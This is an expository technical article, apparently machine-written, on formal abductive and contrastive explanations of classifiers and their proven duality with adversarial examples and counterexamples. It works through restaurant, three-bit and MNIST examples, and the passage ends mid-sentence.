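# Abductive explanations and adversarial examples in classifiers: the formal relation and its use as a safety check

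## Background: sufficient explanations and adversarial examples before 2019

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "decline", or an image of a handwritten digit to a number from 0 to 9. Almost any decision it makes raises the questions of why the input got that class and how little the input would have to change to get another.

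An abductive explanation is one formal way to state what a classifier's decision is based on. It is a set of input features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. An adversarial example is an input close to the original that the classifier puts in a different class. A hospital or bank that relies on a classifier may need to know both what a decision is based on and whether a trivial change to the input would overturn it. Before 2019, researchers had experimental hints that the two notions were connected, but no proof.

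### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give the definitions compactly. There are $m$ features, and feature $i$ takes values from a domain $D_i$. The feature space $\mathbb{F} = D_1 \times \dots \times D_m$ contains every combination of values. A classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to a set of classes, so every input has exactly one class. An instance is a pair $(v, c)$ of an input $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ and its class $c = \kappa(v)$.

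A set of features $X$ is sufficient for the instance if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

In words: every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ gets class $c$, however much it differs from $v$ elsewhere. Another name for a sufficient set is "weak abductive explanation". An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set from which no feature can go:

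$$X \text{ is sufficient, and for every } j \in X,\ X \setminus \{j\} \text{ is not.}$$

A sufficient set $X$ is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because every input that agrees with $v$ on the larger set also agrees with $v$ on the smaller one. So if any proper subset of $X$ were sufficient, $X$ minus some single feature would be sufficient too.

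Every instance has at least one abductive explanation. The set of all features is sufficient, since only $v$ itself agrees with $v$ on every feature, and one can remove features from that set until removing any other would make it insufficient. The resulting minimal set has several names in the literature. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) connects "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" with "prime implicant", an older term from the theory of Boolean functions for a minimal combination of values that forces a function's output.

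To illustrate the definitions, let $\kappa(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ be a function of three bits that equals 1 exactly when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ holds, and take the input $(1,0,0)$, which gets class 0.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Class | Features that differ from (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
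| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 3 |

The row $(1,0,1)$ differs from the instance only in feature 3 and gets class 1, so any sufficient set must contain feature 3. The row $(1,1,0)$ differs only in feature 2 and also gets class 1, so any sufficient set must contain feature 2 as well. Fixing both features at their values in the instance leaves only $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, which both get class 0. So $\{2,3\}$ is sufficient, and because every other sufficient set contains it, it is the only abductive explanation.

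### Adversarial examples and distance

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in work on image recognition published in 2014. They took a network that recognised objects well and searched for the small change to a test image that would most increase the network's error. Changes too slight for a person to see were enough to alter the prediction. Since such a change cannot turn one object into another, they treated the new prediction as a mistake. The formal definition drops that last step and asks only whether the class changes. For an instance $(v,c)$ and a distance $\epsilon > 0$, an adversarial example is any input $x$ with

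$$\lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(x) \ne c.$$

If there is no such $x$, the classifier is locally robust at $v$ for that $\epsilon$.

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. For $p \ge 1$ the formula is $\lVert z \rVert_p = \big(\sum_i |z_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$, where $z$ is the difference between the two inputs. With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and with $p = 2$ it is straight-line distance, the measure used in the first adversarial-example work. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the other two usual cases in terms of images, with $l_0$ as the number of altered pixels and $l_\infty$ as the largest change to any one pixel.

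The choice matters a good deal. Take an image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with brightness from 0 to 1, and compare two ways of altering it:

| Change | $l_0$ | $l_1$ | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel, by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The faint change to the whole image is the smaller of the two under $l_\infty$ but the larger under the other measures. A claim that a classifier has no adversarial examples means little unless it includes both a measure and an $\epsilon$.

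The three-bit function assigns class 1 to the inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Both are at distance 1 from $(1,0,0)$ by all four measures, so both are adversarial examples for $\epsilon = 1$. There are none for any smaller $\epsilon$, because a bit cannot change by less than 1.

### Proving a claim about every input

We can settle the three-bit case with a truth table because the table has only eight rows. A table for black-and-white images of 784 pixels would need $2^{784}$ rows, which is too many to list.

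A solver can test whether $X$ is sufficient without listing the inputs one by one. A solver is a program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. For this test, the constraints are the classifier itself, $x_i = v_i$ for each feature in $X$, and the requirement that the class differ from $c$. Any solution is an exception, an input that agrees with $v$ on $X$ but gets another class. If the solver proves that no solution exists, $X$ is sufficient.

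Such a proof can be short. For $\{2,3\}$ in the three-bit function, the constraints are $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 0$, and "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ holds". Since $x_3 = 0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ must both be 1, which contradicts $x_2 = 0$. The argument doesn't depend on $x_1$, so it covers both of its values. With 700 free features instead of one, the same kind of step can rule out far more inputs than could be checked one by one.

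Three families of solver do this work. SAT solvers handle variables that are true or false, SMT solvers add theories such as arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle linear inequalities over whole and real numbers. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, notes that SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, and that all three families give exact answers given enough time. The underlying problems are hard in the worst case, so a solver may run out of time without proving anything.

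Most of the popular explanation methods before 2019 relied on sampling, which means drawing some inputs, looking at their classes and generalising. Suppose 20 binary features are free and exactly one of their 1,048,576 combinations changes the class. A sample of 1,000 random combinations will miss it about 99.9% of the time. LIME draws inputs near the given one and fits a simpler model to the classifier's outputs. The "anchor" method comes closer to a sufficient set, since it looks for feature values under which the class very probably stays the same, given some distribution over the remaining features. Exceptions are still possible, and Marques-Silva mentions an explanation from this informal tradition that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one.

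Methods for finding adversarial examples divide in the same way. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva point out in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) that most methods with full access to a model follow its gradients towards an error and can miss adversarial examples that exist. They contrast these methods with Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues for networks of rectified linear units (units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero). Reluplex finds an adversarial example if there is one and otherwise proves that there is none.

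### Two proposals of 2018

In 2018, two teams independently proposed explanations with a guarantee over all inputs. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, started from classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features and output "yes" when it reaches a threshold. Such a classifier is a yes-or-no function of the features. They compiled that function into a decision diagram, in which one starts at the top, follows the branch for each feature's value and arrives at "yes" or "no". They then read the explanations off the diagram. Their "PI-explanation" (PI stands for prime implicant) is what was later called an abductive explanation.

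Their running example is a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and adequate grades. An applicant with the first two and not the last two gets a rejection. The only explanation is the failed exam together with the poor grades; with those fixed, nothing about work experience or earlier applications could help. An applicant with all four gets in, and here there are three explanations:

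- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

Neither of the two longer sets contains the short one, and removing any feature from either would make it insufficient. "Minimal" in this literature means that no feature can be removed, which is a weaker condition than having the fewest features possible.

On real data the explanations were longer. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91.0% accuracy. One Republican's classification had 30 explanations, and the two shortest used 9 votes each. Someone shown only one of the 30 would have a correct explanation but little idea how many others there were. Compiling even a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest kind they treated, is also NP-hard, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the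 number of features.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed sufficient explanations without the diagram. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it; here the feature values are the hypotheses and the prediction is the observation. The method requires only a model that can be written as constraints and a solver that can answer questions about them. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. It drops the feature if the solver proves that the remaining set is still sufficient, and keeps it if the solver finds an exception. On the three-bit function, it drops feature 1, keeps feature 2 because the solver finds $(1,1,0)$, and keeps feature 3 because the solver finds $(1,0,1)$, which leaves $\{2,3\}$. The procedure needs one solver call per feature.

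Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, over 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. With a MILP solver, computing an explanation took between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and the explanations kept about 60% of the features. On the congressional voting data, the networks' decisions for the same Republican had explanations of 3 to 5 votes, whereas the shortest explanation for the earlier classifier had 9. They suggested that neural networks might generalise better, but the comparison is between different classifiers, and a short explanation shows only that a few votes are enough to determine that network's decision.

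On images, the method was slow and produced large explanations. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, one explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The SMT solvers produced no explanation within an hour. The explanation also depended on the order in which the procedure tried to remove pixels. When it started at the top left corner and worked down, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom. The result was logically correct but did little to help a person understand why the digit is a 3. When the procedure started with pixels far from the centre, the resulting pictures were easier to read.

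### Conflicts, diagnoses and hitting sets

The mathematics later used to relate explanations to adversarial examples came from work on fault diagnosis. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) examined how to determine which components of a system could have failed when its behaviour contradicts its description. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observed behaviour. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for that behaviour.

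A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A diagnosis must be a hitting set because, if it missed a conflict, every component in that conflict would be assumed healthy, which the definition of a conflict rules out.

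Teaching material from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County uses the example of a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three bits and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. Gate X1 outputs 1 if the first two input bits differ. X2 outputs 1 if X1's output differs from the third bit, and this output is the sum. A1 outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1, and A2 outputs 1 if X1's output and the third bit are both 1. O1 outputs a carry of 1 if either A1 or A2 outputs 1. For inputs 1, 0 and 1, a healthy circuit gives sum 0 and carry 1. Suppose the circuit instead gives sum 1 and carry 0.

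If X1 and X2 both worked, the sum would be 0, so $\{X1, X2\}$ is a conflict. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, the carry would be 1, so $\{X1, A2, O1\}$ is another. X1 is in both conflicts, so it hits them by itself. A diagnosis without X1 needs X2 to hit the first conflict and either A2 or O1 to hit the second. The diagnoses are therefore $\{X1\}$, $\{X2, A2\}$ and $\{X2, O1\}$.

The diagnoses also determine the conflicts. A set that hits all three diagnoses must contain X1 and either X2 or both A2 and O1, and the minimal sets that do so are the two conflicts. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's algorithm, as he had described it, could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof. Marques-Silva traces the same two-way relation through other parts of logic, including the study of contradictory sets of constraints, where it links the minimal contradictory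 subsets to the minimal repairs.

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues were already using hitting sets to find explanations with the fewest features. For each exception, a sufficient set must fix at least one feature in which the exception differs from the instance, or the exception would remain possible. The algorithm therefore computes a smallest set that hits every exception found so far, uses the solver to look for a new exception, and repeats until there is none. On the three-bit function, the exceptions $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ give the sets $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$, and the smallest set that hits both is $\{2,3\}$. The algorithm needs exponentially many solver calls in the worst case, and on the digit images no run finished within an hour.

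### The state of the question in 2018

An exception in that algorithm is an input that gets a different class, so it closely resembles an adversarial example. However, an exception must agree with the instance on certain features and may lie any distance away, while an adversarial example may differ in any feature but must lie within $\epsilon$. Huang and Marques-Silva later suggested that this difference might be why the connection had stayed elusive.

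Meanwhile, the evidence for a connection came from experiments with other kinds of explanation, which Ignatiev and colleagues review in their 2019 paper. Tomsett and colleagues argued that adversarial examples can make a model easier to interpret and vice versa, because adversarial and ordinary inputs activate a network's neurons in different patterns. One detection method looked for neurons that respond to attributes a person can perceive, and flagged an input as adversarial if the network had reached its decision without them. Another proposal penalised a network during training for reacting sharply to small changes in its input, to improve both its resistance to adversarial examples and its gradient-based explanations. Chalasani and colleagues proposed training on adversarial examples to obtain simpler models that people could read more easily.

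These findings concern particular models and training methods, so it is hard to see how more of them would have established a general law. A heat map of important pixels doesn't specify what happens when the other pixels change, so no adversarial example can refute it. A sufficient set is supposed to guarantee the prediction however the other pixels change, so a single exception refutes it. Explanations of this kind were available from 2018, which made a theorem possible. The first theorem, that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, followed in 2019.

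## 2019: every explanation conflicts with every counterexample

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues presented the first proof of a relation between explanations and adversarial examples. Their first theorem states that every set of feature values that guarantees a class conflicts with every set that rules it out. This theorem does not involve a particular input or a distance from it. A second theorem includes both and gives a way to construct the closest adversarial example from a full list of explanations.

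### Guaranteeing a class and ruling it out

A set of feature values, such as $\{x_2 = 0,\ x_3 = 0\}$, is consistent if it doesn't give any feature two different values. An input matches the set if it has all the listed values, whatever its other values are.

An absolute explanation of a class $\pi$ is a consistent set $E$ such that

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \ x \text{ matches } E \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \pi,$$

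and removing any value from $E$ would make this false. A counterexample to $\pi$ is a consistent set $C$ such that

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \ x \text{ matches } C \rightarrow \kappa(x) \ne \pi,$$

again with no value to spare. "Counterexample" usually means a single case that refutes a claim. Here it means a set of values that thousands of inputs may match, all of them outside class $\pi$.

The three-bit function from the previous section outputs 1 when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ holds. Its class 0 has two absolute explanations, $\{x_1 = 0, x_3 = 0\}$ and $\{x_2 = 0, x_3 = 0\}$, and two counterexamples, $\{x_3 = 1\}$ and $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$. The input $(1,0,0)$ matches only $\{x_2 = 0, x_3 = 0\}$, and its only abductive explanation is features 2 and 3. In general, an input's abductive explanations correspond to the absolute explanations it matches.

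Two sets break each other if they give some feature different values. For instance, $\{x_2 = 0, x_3 = 0\}$ breaks $\{x_3 = 1\}$ at feature 3 and $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$ at feature 2.

### Why the two must conflict

Theorem 1 of the paper by Ignatiev and colleagues is that every absolute explanation of a class breaks every counterexample to that class, and vice versa. The published proof uses a chain of logical formulas for each direction, and the paper's reviewers suggested making the proofs more intuitive. There is also a short proof by contradiction.

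Suppose an explanation $E$ and a counterexample $C$ do not break each other. Then no feature has different values in $E$ and $C$, so we can build an input that matches both by giving each feature the value that $E$ or $C$ lists for it, and any value if neither lists one. This input matches $E$, so its class is $\pi$. It also matches $C$, so its class is not $\pi$. No input has two classes, so $E$ and $C$ must break each other. Breaking is symmetric, so this covers both directions.

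The proof assumes that the classifier gives each input exactly one class, which the paper states. It also needs every combination of feature values to count as an input. If the features include a person's age and years of employment, the input we build might be a ten-year-old with thirty years of employment. If we excluded such combinations from the feature space, an explanation that mentions only age and a counterexample that mentions only employment could both exist without conflicting.

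The theorem otherwise holds whether the classifier is a neural network or a list of rules. The features need no order or distance, since "French" and "Thai" conflict just as 3 and 4 do. The proof doesn't use minimality either, so any set of values that guarantees a class breaks any set that rules it out.

### From one list to the other

Theorem 1 does not establish whether a set that breaks every counterexample must be an explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues answer this in a remark that draws on earlier work, including Reiter's on hitting sets. The absolute explanations of a class are exactly the minimal consistent sets that break all of its counterexamples. The same holds with explanations and counterexamples swapped.

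To see why, let $S$ be any consistent set. If $S$ guarantees $\pi$, it breaks every counterexample, by the argument above. If $S$ does not guarantee $\pi$, some input $x$ matches $S$ and gets another class. The complete list of $x$'s values rules out $\pi$, because only $x$ matches it. Removing values from that list one at a time, for as long as the rest still rule out $\pi$, leaves a counterexample. $S$ does not break this counterexample, because both contain only values of $x$.

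So the sets that break every counterexample are exactly the sets that guarantee $\pi$, and the minimal ones are the explanations. The same argument with "$\pi$" and "not $\pi$" swapped throughout proves the converse.

The paper's definition of a counterexample requires the set to guarantee one particular class other than $\pi$, but the proofs use only the fact that the class is not $\pi$. Ignatiev's later poster, *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the broader definition used above. The two definitions are equivalent with two classes but can differ with three.

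Suppose a bank's classifier declines everyone with a low income, and either approves people with a high income or refers them to a clerk, depending on their debts. The only explanation of "decline" is low income, and the only minimal set that breaks it is high income. High income rules out "decline" but doesn't guarantee either of the other two classes, so it fails the narrower definition. That definition instead gives two counterexamples, high income with large debts and high income with small debts. One can still recover the explanation from these counterexamples, but not the reverse.

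### The restaurant example

The paper's running example comes from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. Ten features describe a visit to a restaurant, and the classifier predicts whether the customer will wait for a table. An off-the-shelf tool produced these rules from the data:

- Wait if there are some patrons and the estimated wait is 60 minutes or less.
- Wait if it is the weekend, the price is below the top band, and the estimated wait is 60 minutes or less.
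- Don't wait if it is a weekday and the restaurant is empty or full.
- Don't wait if the estimated wait is over 60 minutes.
- Don't wait if the restaurant is empty or full and the price is in the top band.

Every possible customer fits at least one rule, and no customer fits both a "wait" rule and a "don't wait" rule, so the rules always give exactly one prediction. Only four of the ten features affect the prediction, and the rules test them with yes-or-no conditions.

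"Wait" has two absolute explanations:

- **A:** some patrons; 60 minutes or less
- **B:** weekend; lower price; 60 minutes or less

A counterexample must contradict something in A and something in B. There are two ways to contradict A and three to contradict B, which makes six combinations.

| Contradiction of A | Contradiction of B | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| over 60 | over 60 | yes |
| over 60 | weekday | no, "over 60" is enough |
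| over 60 | top price | no, "over 60" is enough |
| empty or full | over 60 | no, "over 60" is enough |
| empty or full | weekday | yes |
| empty or full | top price | yes |

The three minimal combinations are the counterexamples, and they coincide with the conditions of the three "don't wait" rules.

The explanations can be derived from the counterexamples in a similar way. The counterexample "over 60" contains a single value, so any set that breaks it must include "60 or less". The other two counterexamples both contain "empty or full", so adding "some patrons" breaks both and gives A. Without "some patrons", a set must include "weekend" to break one and "lower price" to break the other, which gives B. Any other set that breaks all three counterexamples contains A or B, so it is not minimal.

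The example departs from the definitions in one way, by grouping feature values. "60 or less" covers three of the four possible estimates, and "empty or full" covers two values of another feature. If each set may list only single values, there are nine explanations and five counterexamples, but the relation between them is the same.

Marques-Silva's survey restates the theorem using a classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. The possible lengths are 3, 4 and 5. The classifier answers "dolphin" unless the animal has gills, or has few teeth and length 4. The explanations of "not a dolphin" are therefore {gills} and {few teeth, length 4}. A counterexample must contradict both, so it needs "no gills" together with "many teeth", "length 3" or "length 5", which gives three counterexamples.

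The survey's table lists only the counterexamples with "many teeth" and "length 3". Anyone working backwards from those two would find that {few teeth, length 5} conflicts with both and conclude that it guarantees "not a dolphin". But the classifier labels an animal with no gills, few teeth and length 5 a dolphin. The omission doesn't affect the survey's argument, but it shows that an incomplete list of counterexamples can produce a false explanation.

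### The closest adversarial example

Theorem 2 starts from a particular instance. Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example here as the closest input that the classifier assigns to a different class, with no limit $\epsilon$ on its distance. To find it, one derives all the counterexamples from the explanations, then changes the instance just enough to match each counterexample in turn, starting from the original instance each time. The resulting input closest to the original instance is the adversarial example.

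The paper's sample customer is hungry and has a reservation at a French restaurant in the top price band. It is a weekday and it isn't raining. The restaurant has some patrons, no bar, and an estimated wait of 0 to 10 minutes, and there is an alternative nearby. Explanation A applies, so the prediction is "wait".

| Counterexample | Already true of this customer | Feature to change | Number changed |
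|---|---|---|---|
| over 60 | nothing | estimated wait | 1 |
| empty or full; weekday | weekday | patrons | 1 |
| empty or full; top price | top price | patrons | 1 |

If distance is the number of changed features, all three counterexamples are equally close. The nearest customers who don't wait differ from this one in only one of the ten features. Either the estimated wait is over 60 minutes, the restaurant is empty, or it is full.

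Measuring distance in steps between ordered values breaks the tie. The estimates come in four ordered bands, so going from "0 to 10" to "over 60" takes three steps, while going from "some" patrons to "none" or "full" takes one. By this measure, the adversarial examples are the two customers at an empty or a full restaurant.

The construction requires that restoring a changed feature to its original value never increases the input's distance from the instance, a condition the paper doesn't state. Under this condition, the construction is correct. Any input with a different class from the instance matches some counterexample. If we restore every feature outside that counterexample to the instance's value, the input still matches the counterexample, so its class is still different, and its distance hasn't grown. Therefore, no adversarial example can be closer than the closest one the construction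 finds.

The usual measures $l_0$, $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ all satisfy the condition, but measures that account for correlations between features may not. Suppose two features normally rise and fall together, and the squared distance for changes $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1.8\,z_1 z_2$. Raising only the first feature by 1 gives a squared distance of 1, while raising both by 1 gives 0.2. If a counterexample lists only the first feature, restoring the second to its original value would replace the closer input with a more distant one.

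If the closest adversarial example is at distance $d$, the classifier is locally robust at that instance for every $\epsilon < d$ and for no $\epsilon \geq d$. But finding $d$ from explanations and counterexamples is an indirect way to check a small neighbourhood, because it requires those for the entire feature space. Explanations that consider only inputs within $\epsilon$ of the instance came later, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a similar duality holds for them.

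*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites the paper to support a warning that explanations may reveal enough about a model for someone to construct adversarial examples. Theorem 2 shows that the warning is right for a complete list of explanations. Anyone who knows A and B can derive all three counterexamples without running the classifier.

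A single explanation reveals much less. From A alone, an attacker could tell that a customer who matches A will wait unless the number of patrons or the estimated wait changes, but not which change would be enough to change the prediction. For the sample customer, a full restaurant is enough, but if it were also the weekend and the restaurant were cheaper, the prediction would still be "wait".

### Computing the explanations

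All of this presupposes a complete list of explanations or of counterexamples. The paper's Algorithm 1 finds every explanation by building up both lists together, with a solver to check candidates:

1. Start with the empty set as the candidate explanation.
2. Ask the solver whether the candidate guarantees the class. If it does, save it as an explanation.
3. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input that matches the candidate and gets another class. Try to drop each of that input's values in turn, and keep only those needed to guarantee the other class. Save the result as a counterexample.
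4. Compute a new candidate, a smallest set that breaks all the counterexamples found so far. Return to step 2, or stop if there is no such set.

For the algorithm to finish, the new candidate in step 4 must not contain any explanation already saved, because otherwise the same set could keep coming up.

On the restaurant rules, a run might go as follows.

| Candidate | Guarantees "wait"? | Saved |
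|---|---|---|
| empty set | no | counterexample: over 60 |
| 60 or less | no | counterexample: empty or full; weekday |
| 60 or less; weekend | no | counterexample: empty or full; top price |
| 60 or less; some patrons | yes | explanation A |
| 60 or less; weekend; lower price | yes | explanation B |

After the fifth candidate, every set that breaks all three counterexamples contains A or B, so the run ends.

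A candidate that passes the check is minimal. If a smaller part of it also guaranteed the class, then by Theorem 1 that part would break every counterexample. The algorithm looks for the smallest sets first, so it would have chosen that part instead.

The run makes five candidate checks. If we count only the four features that matter, reducing each of the three counterexamples takes another four solver calls, for a total of 17. A truth table of the four conditions has only 16 rows, so writing it out would have been simpler here. With all ten features and their individual values, there are 9,216 possible inputs, but finding the nine explanations and five counterexamples takes at most 64 calls. The algorithm saves work when most features are irrelevant to most decisions.

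When every feature is relevant to every decision, listing all the explanations and counterexamples is no shorter than listing all the inputs. Take a classifier that reports whether the number of 1s among 20 bits is even. Changing any bit changes the answer, so each explanation and each counterexample must list all 20 values. There are 524,288 of each, which together equal the number of possible inputs. A reviewer of the paper by Ignatiev and colleagues raised this difficulty, objecting that the computation can grow to the order of the size of the feature space, which is intractable even for simple problems.

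The paper acknowledges that the solver's checks are NP-hard, as is finding a smallest set that breaks the known counterexamples, and that the number of explanations and counterexamples can be exponential. It argues that this worst case is uncommon in some practical settings, but its experiment is too restricted to show whether this holds for image classifiers.

### Fives and sixes

Ignatiev and colleagues tried the algorithm on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with neural networks trained to tell 5 from 6. They encoded the networks as linear constraints for a MILP solver and ran everything on a laptop. They made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch of pixels vary, 20 in the image of a 5 and 7 in the image of a 6. They chose these patches because they expected those pixels to be crucial to the decision.

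For the 5, the algorithm found 20 explanations of one pixel each and one counterexample. If any one of the 20 pixels is black, the network predicts 5 whatever the colours of the other 19. The counterexample makes all 20 white, and the network then predicts 6. For the 6, there were 7 explanations of one pixel each, and the only counterexample made all 7 pixels black, which changed the prediction to 5. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so the counterexamples add to the strokes of the 5 and remove parts of the strokes of the 6.

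When there is only one counterexample, a set of pixel values breaks it by contradicting any one of its values. A counterexample of 20 white pixels therefore yields exactly 20 minimal explanations, each a single black pixel. Conversely, a set that breaks all 20 explanations must make every pixel white, so the all-white patch is the only counterexample. Both results hold because only one of the 1,048,576 ways to colour the patch produces a 6. For the 7-pixel patch, only one of the 128 ways produces a 5.

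The theorem already has a proof, so a mismatch between the lists would have meant a bug in the program. The test shows that a solver can complete both lists for a small but real neural network when 20 pixels are free. The paper gives no running times, and the two images with hand-picked patches don't indicate how long the lists would be for a whole digit. Ignatiev and colleagues limited the patches because there were so many explanations and counterexamples. The outcome was also about as simple as it could be, since none of the counterexamples overlapped.

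The one-pixel explanations are also less impressive than they sound, because each holds only while the 764 pixels outside the patch keep their values. Together, 765 of the 784 pixels guarantee the classification as 5. Some of those 765 may be unnecessary, but the test did not try to remove any.

An attack based on the 20-pixel counterexample may also change fewer than 20 pixels, because patch pixels that are already white in the original image can stay as they are. If 12 of the 20 are black, the attack changes those 12, and the original image matches only the 12 explanations that concern them. The other 8 explanations still conflict with the counterexample, as Theorem 1 requires, but at pixels that the attack leaves alone. Similarly, when the room fills up in the restaurant example, the counterexample "empty or full; weekday" conflicts with explanation B only at "weekday", which was already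 true of the customer. Only the explanations that the original input matches help identify which features an attack must change.

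## 2020: the relation for a single input

The 2019 theorem covers all inputs, so to find out what would change the decision about one restaurant customer, we first had to derive every counterexample in the feature space. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a result for single instances in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They showed that an instance's abductive explanations determine the minimal sets of features whose change can alter its prediction, and vice versa.

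### Contrastive explanations

For an instance $(v, c)$, a set of features $Y$ permits a change if

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \ne c.$$

A set of features $Y$ permits a change if some input that differs from $v$ only in features from $Y$ gets another class. Such an input is a witness for $Y$. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a set that permits a change but would not if any feature were removed from it. An abductive explanation answers a question like "Why did I get the loan?", while a contrastive explanation answers "Why didn't I get the loan?" by listing features that would have had to be different.

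The three-bit function from the earlier sections outputs 1 when ($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$ holds, so it puts $(1,0,0)$ in class 0. Changing feature 2 alone gives $(1,1,0)$, and changing feature 3 alone gives $(1,0,1)$. Both are in class 1, so $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ are contrastive explanations. Changing feature 1 alone gives $(0,0,0)$, which is still in class 0. Every other non-empty set contains feature 2 or 3, so it is not minimal.

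A contrastive explanation doesn't specify how far the features have to move. If the explanation for a declined applicant is $\{\text{income}\}$, approval might require another £100 a year or another £1 million. Later versions added a distance limit.

### Why each kind determines the other

The 2020 theorem states that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. At $(1,0,0)$, the contrastive explanations are $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$. The only minimal set that shares a feature with each of them is $\{2,3\}$, which is the abductive explanation. In the other direction, the minimal sets that share a feature with $\{2,3\}$ are $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$.

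Ignatiev and colleagues derived this from Reiter's theorem on diagnosis, and Marques-Silva spells out the translation in his survey. Each feature is a component that "works" if it keeps its value from the instance. The observation to explain is that the class is not $c$. If every component worked, the input would be $v$ and its class would be $c$, so at least one component must have failed. A minimal conflict is a minimal set of features that cannot all keep their values if the class changes, which is an abductive explanation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of features whose change accounts for the new class, which is a contrastive explanation.

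There is also a direct proof. Let $S$ be any set of features.

- Suppose $S$ shares no feature with some contrastive explanation $Y$. The witness for $Y$ agrees with $v$ on all of $S$ and has another class, so $S$ is not sufficient.
- Suppose $S$ is not sufficient. Then some input $x$ agrees with $v$ on $S$ and has another class. The features in which $x$ differs from $v$ permit a change, so they include a contrastive explanation, and $S$ shares no feature with it.

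So the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. The other half of the theorem starts from the fact that $Y$ permits a change exactly when the features outside $Y$ are not sufficient. They are not sufficient exactly when they contain no abductive explanation, which means that $Y$ hits every abductive explanation. The minimal sets that do so are the contrastive explanations.

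It follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. Also, a feature occurs in every abductive explanation if and only if it is a contrastive explanation by itself.

The theorem requires that any class other than $c$ count as a change. The bank in the earlier example declines everyone with a low income. If it also refers people with a high income and large debts to a clerk and approves the rest, an applicant with a low income and large debts is declined, and the only abductive explanation is $\{\text{income}\}$. To be approved, the applicant would have to change both features in $\{\text{income}, \text{debts}\}$. The minimal hitting sets of that set are $\{\text{income}\}$ and $\{\text{debts}\}$, but $\{\text{debts}\}$ is not an abductive explanation because large debts don't guarantee "decline". They do guarantee "not approved",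 so the duality holds if we treat "decline" and "refer" as one class.

### What changed from 2019

The 2019 theorem relates sets of feature values that don't belong to any particular instance. An explanation and a counterexample conflict when they give different values to at least one feature. In the 2020 theorem, both kinds of explanation are sets of features of a single instance, and they overlap by sharing at least one feature.

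We can get from counterexamples to contrastive explanations by deleting the values that the instance already has. The features that remain are the ones to change, and any set that contains another one drops out. The three-bit function has two counterexamples to class 0, $\{x_3 = 1\}$ and $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$. They lead to different contrastive explanations for each input in that class:

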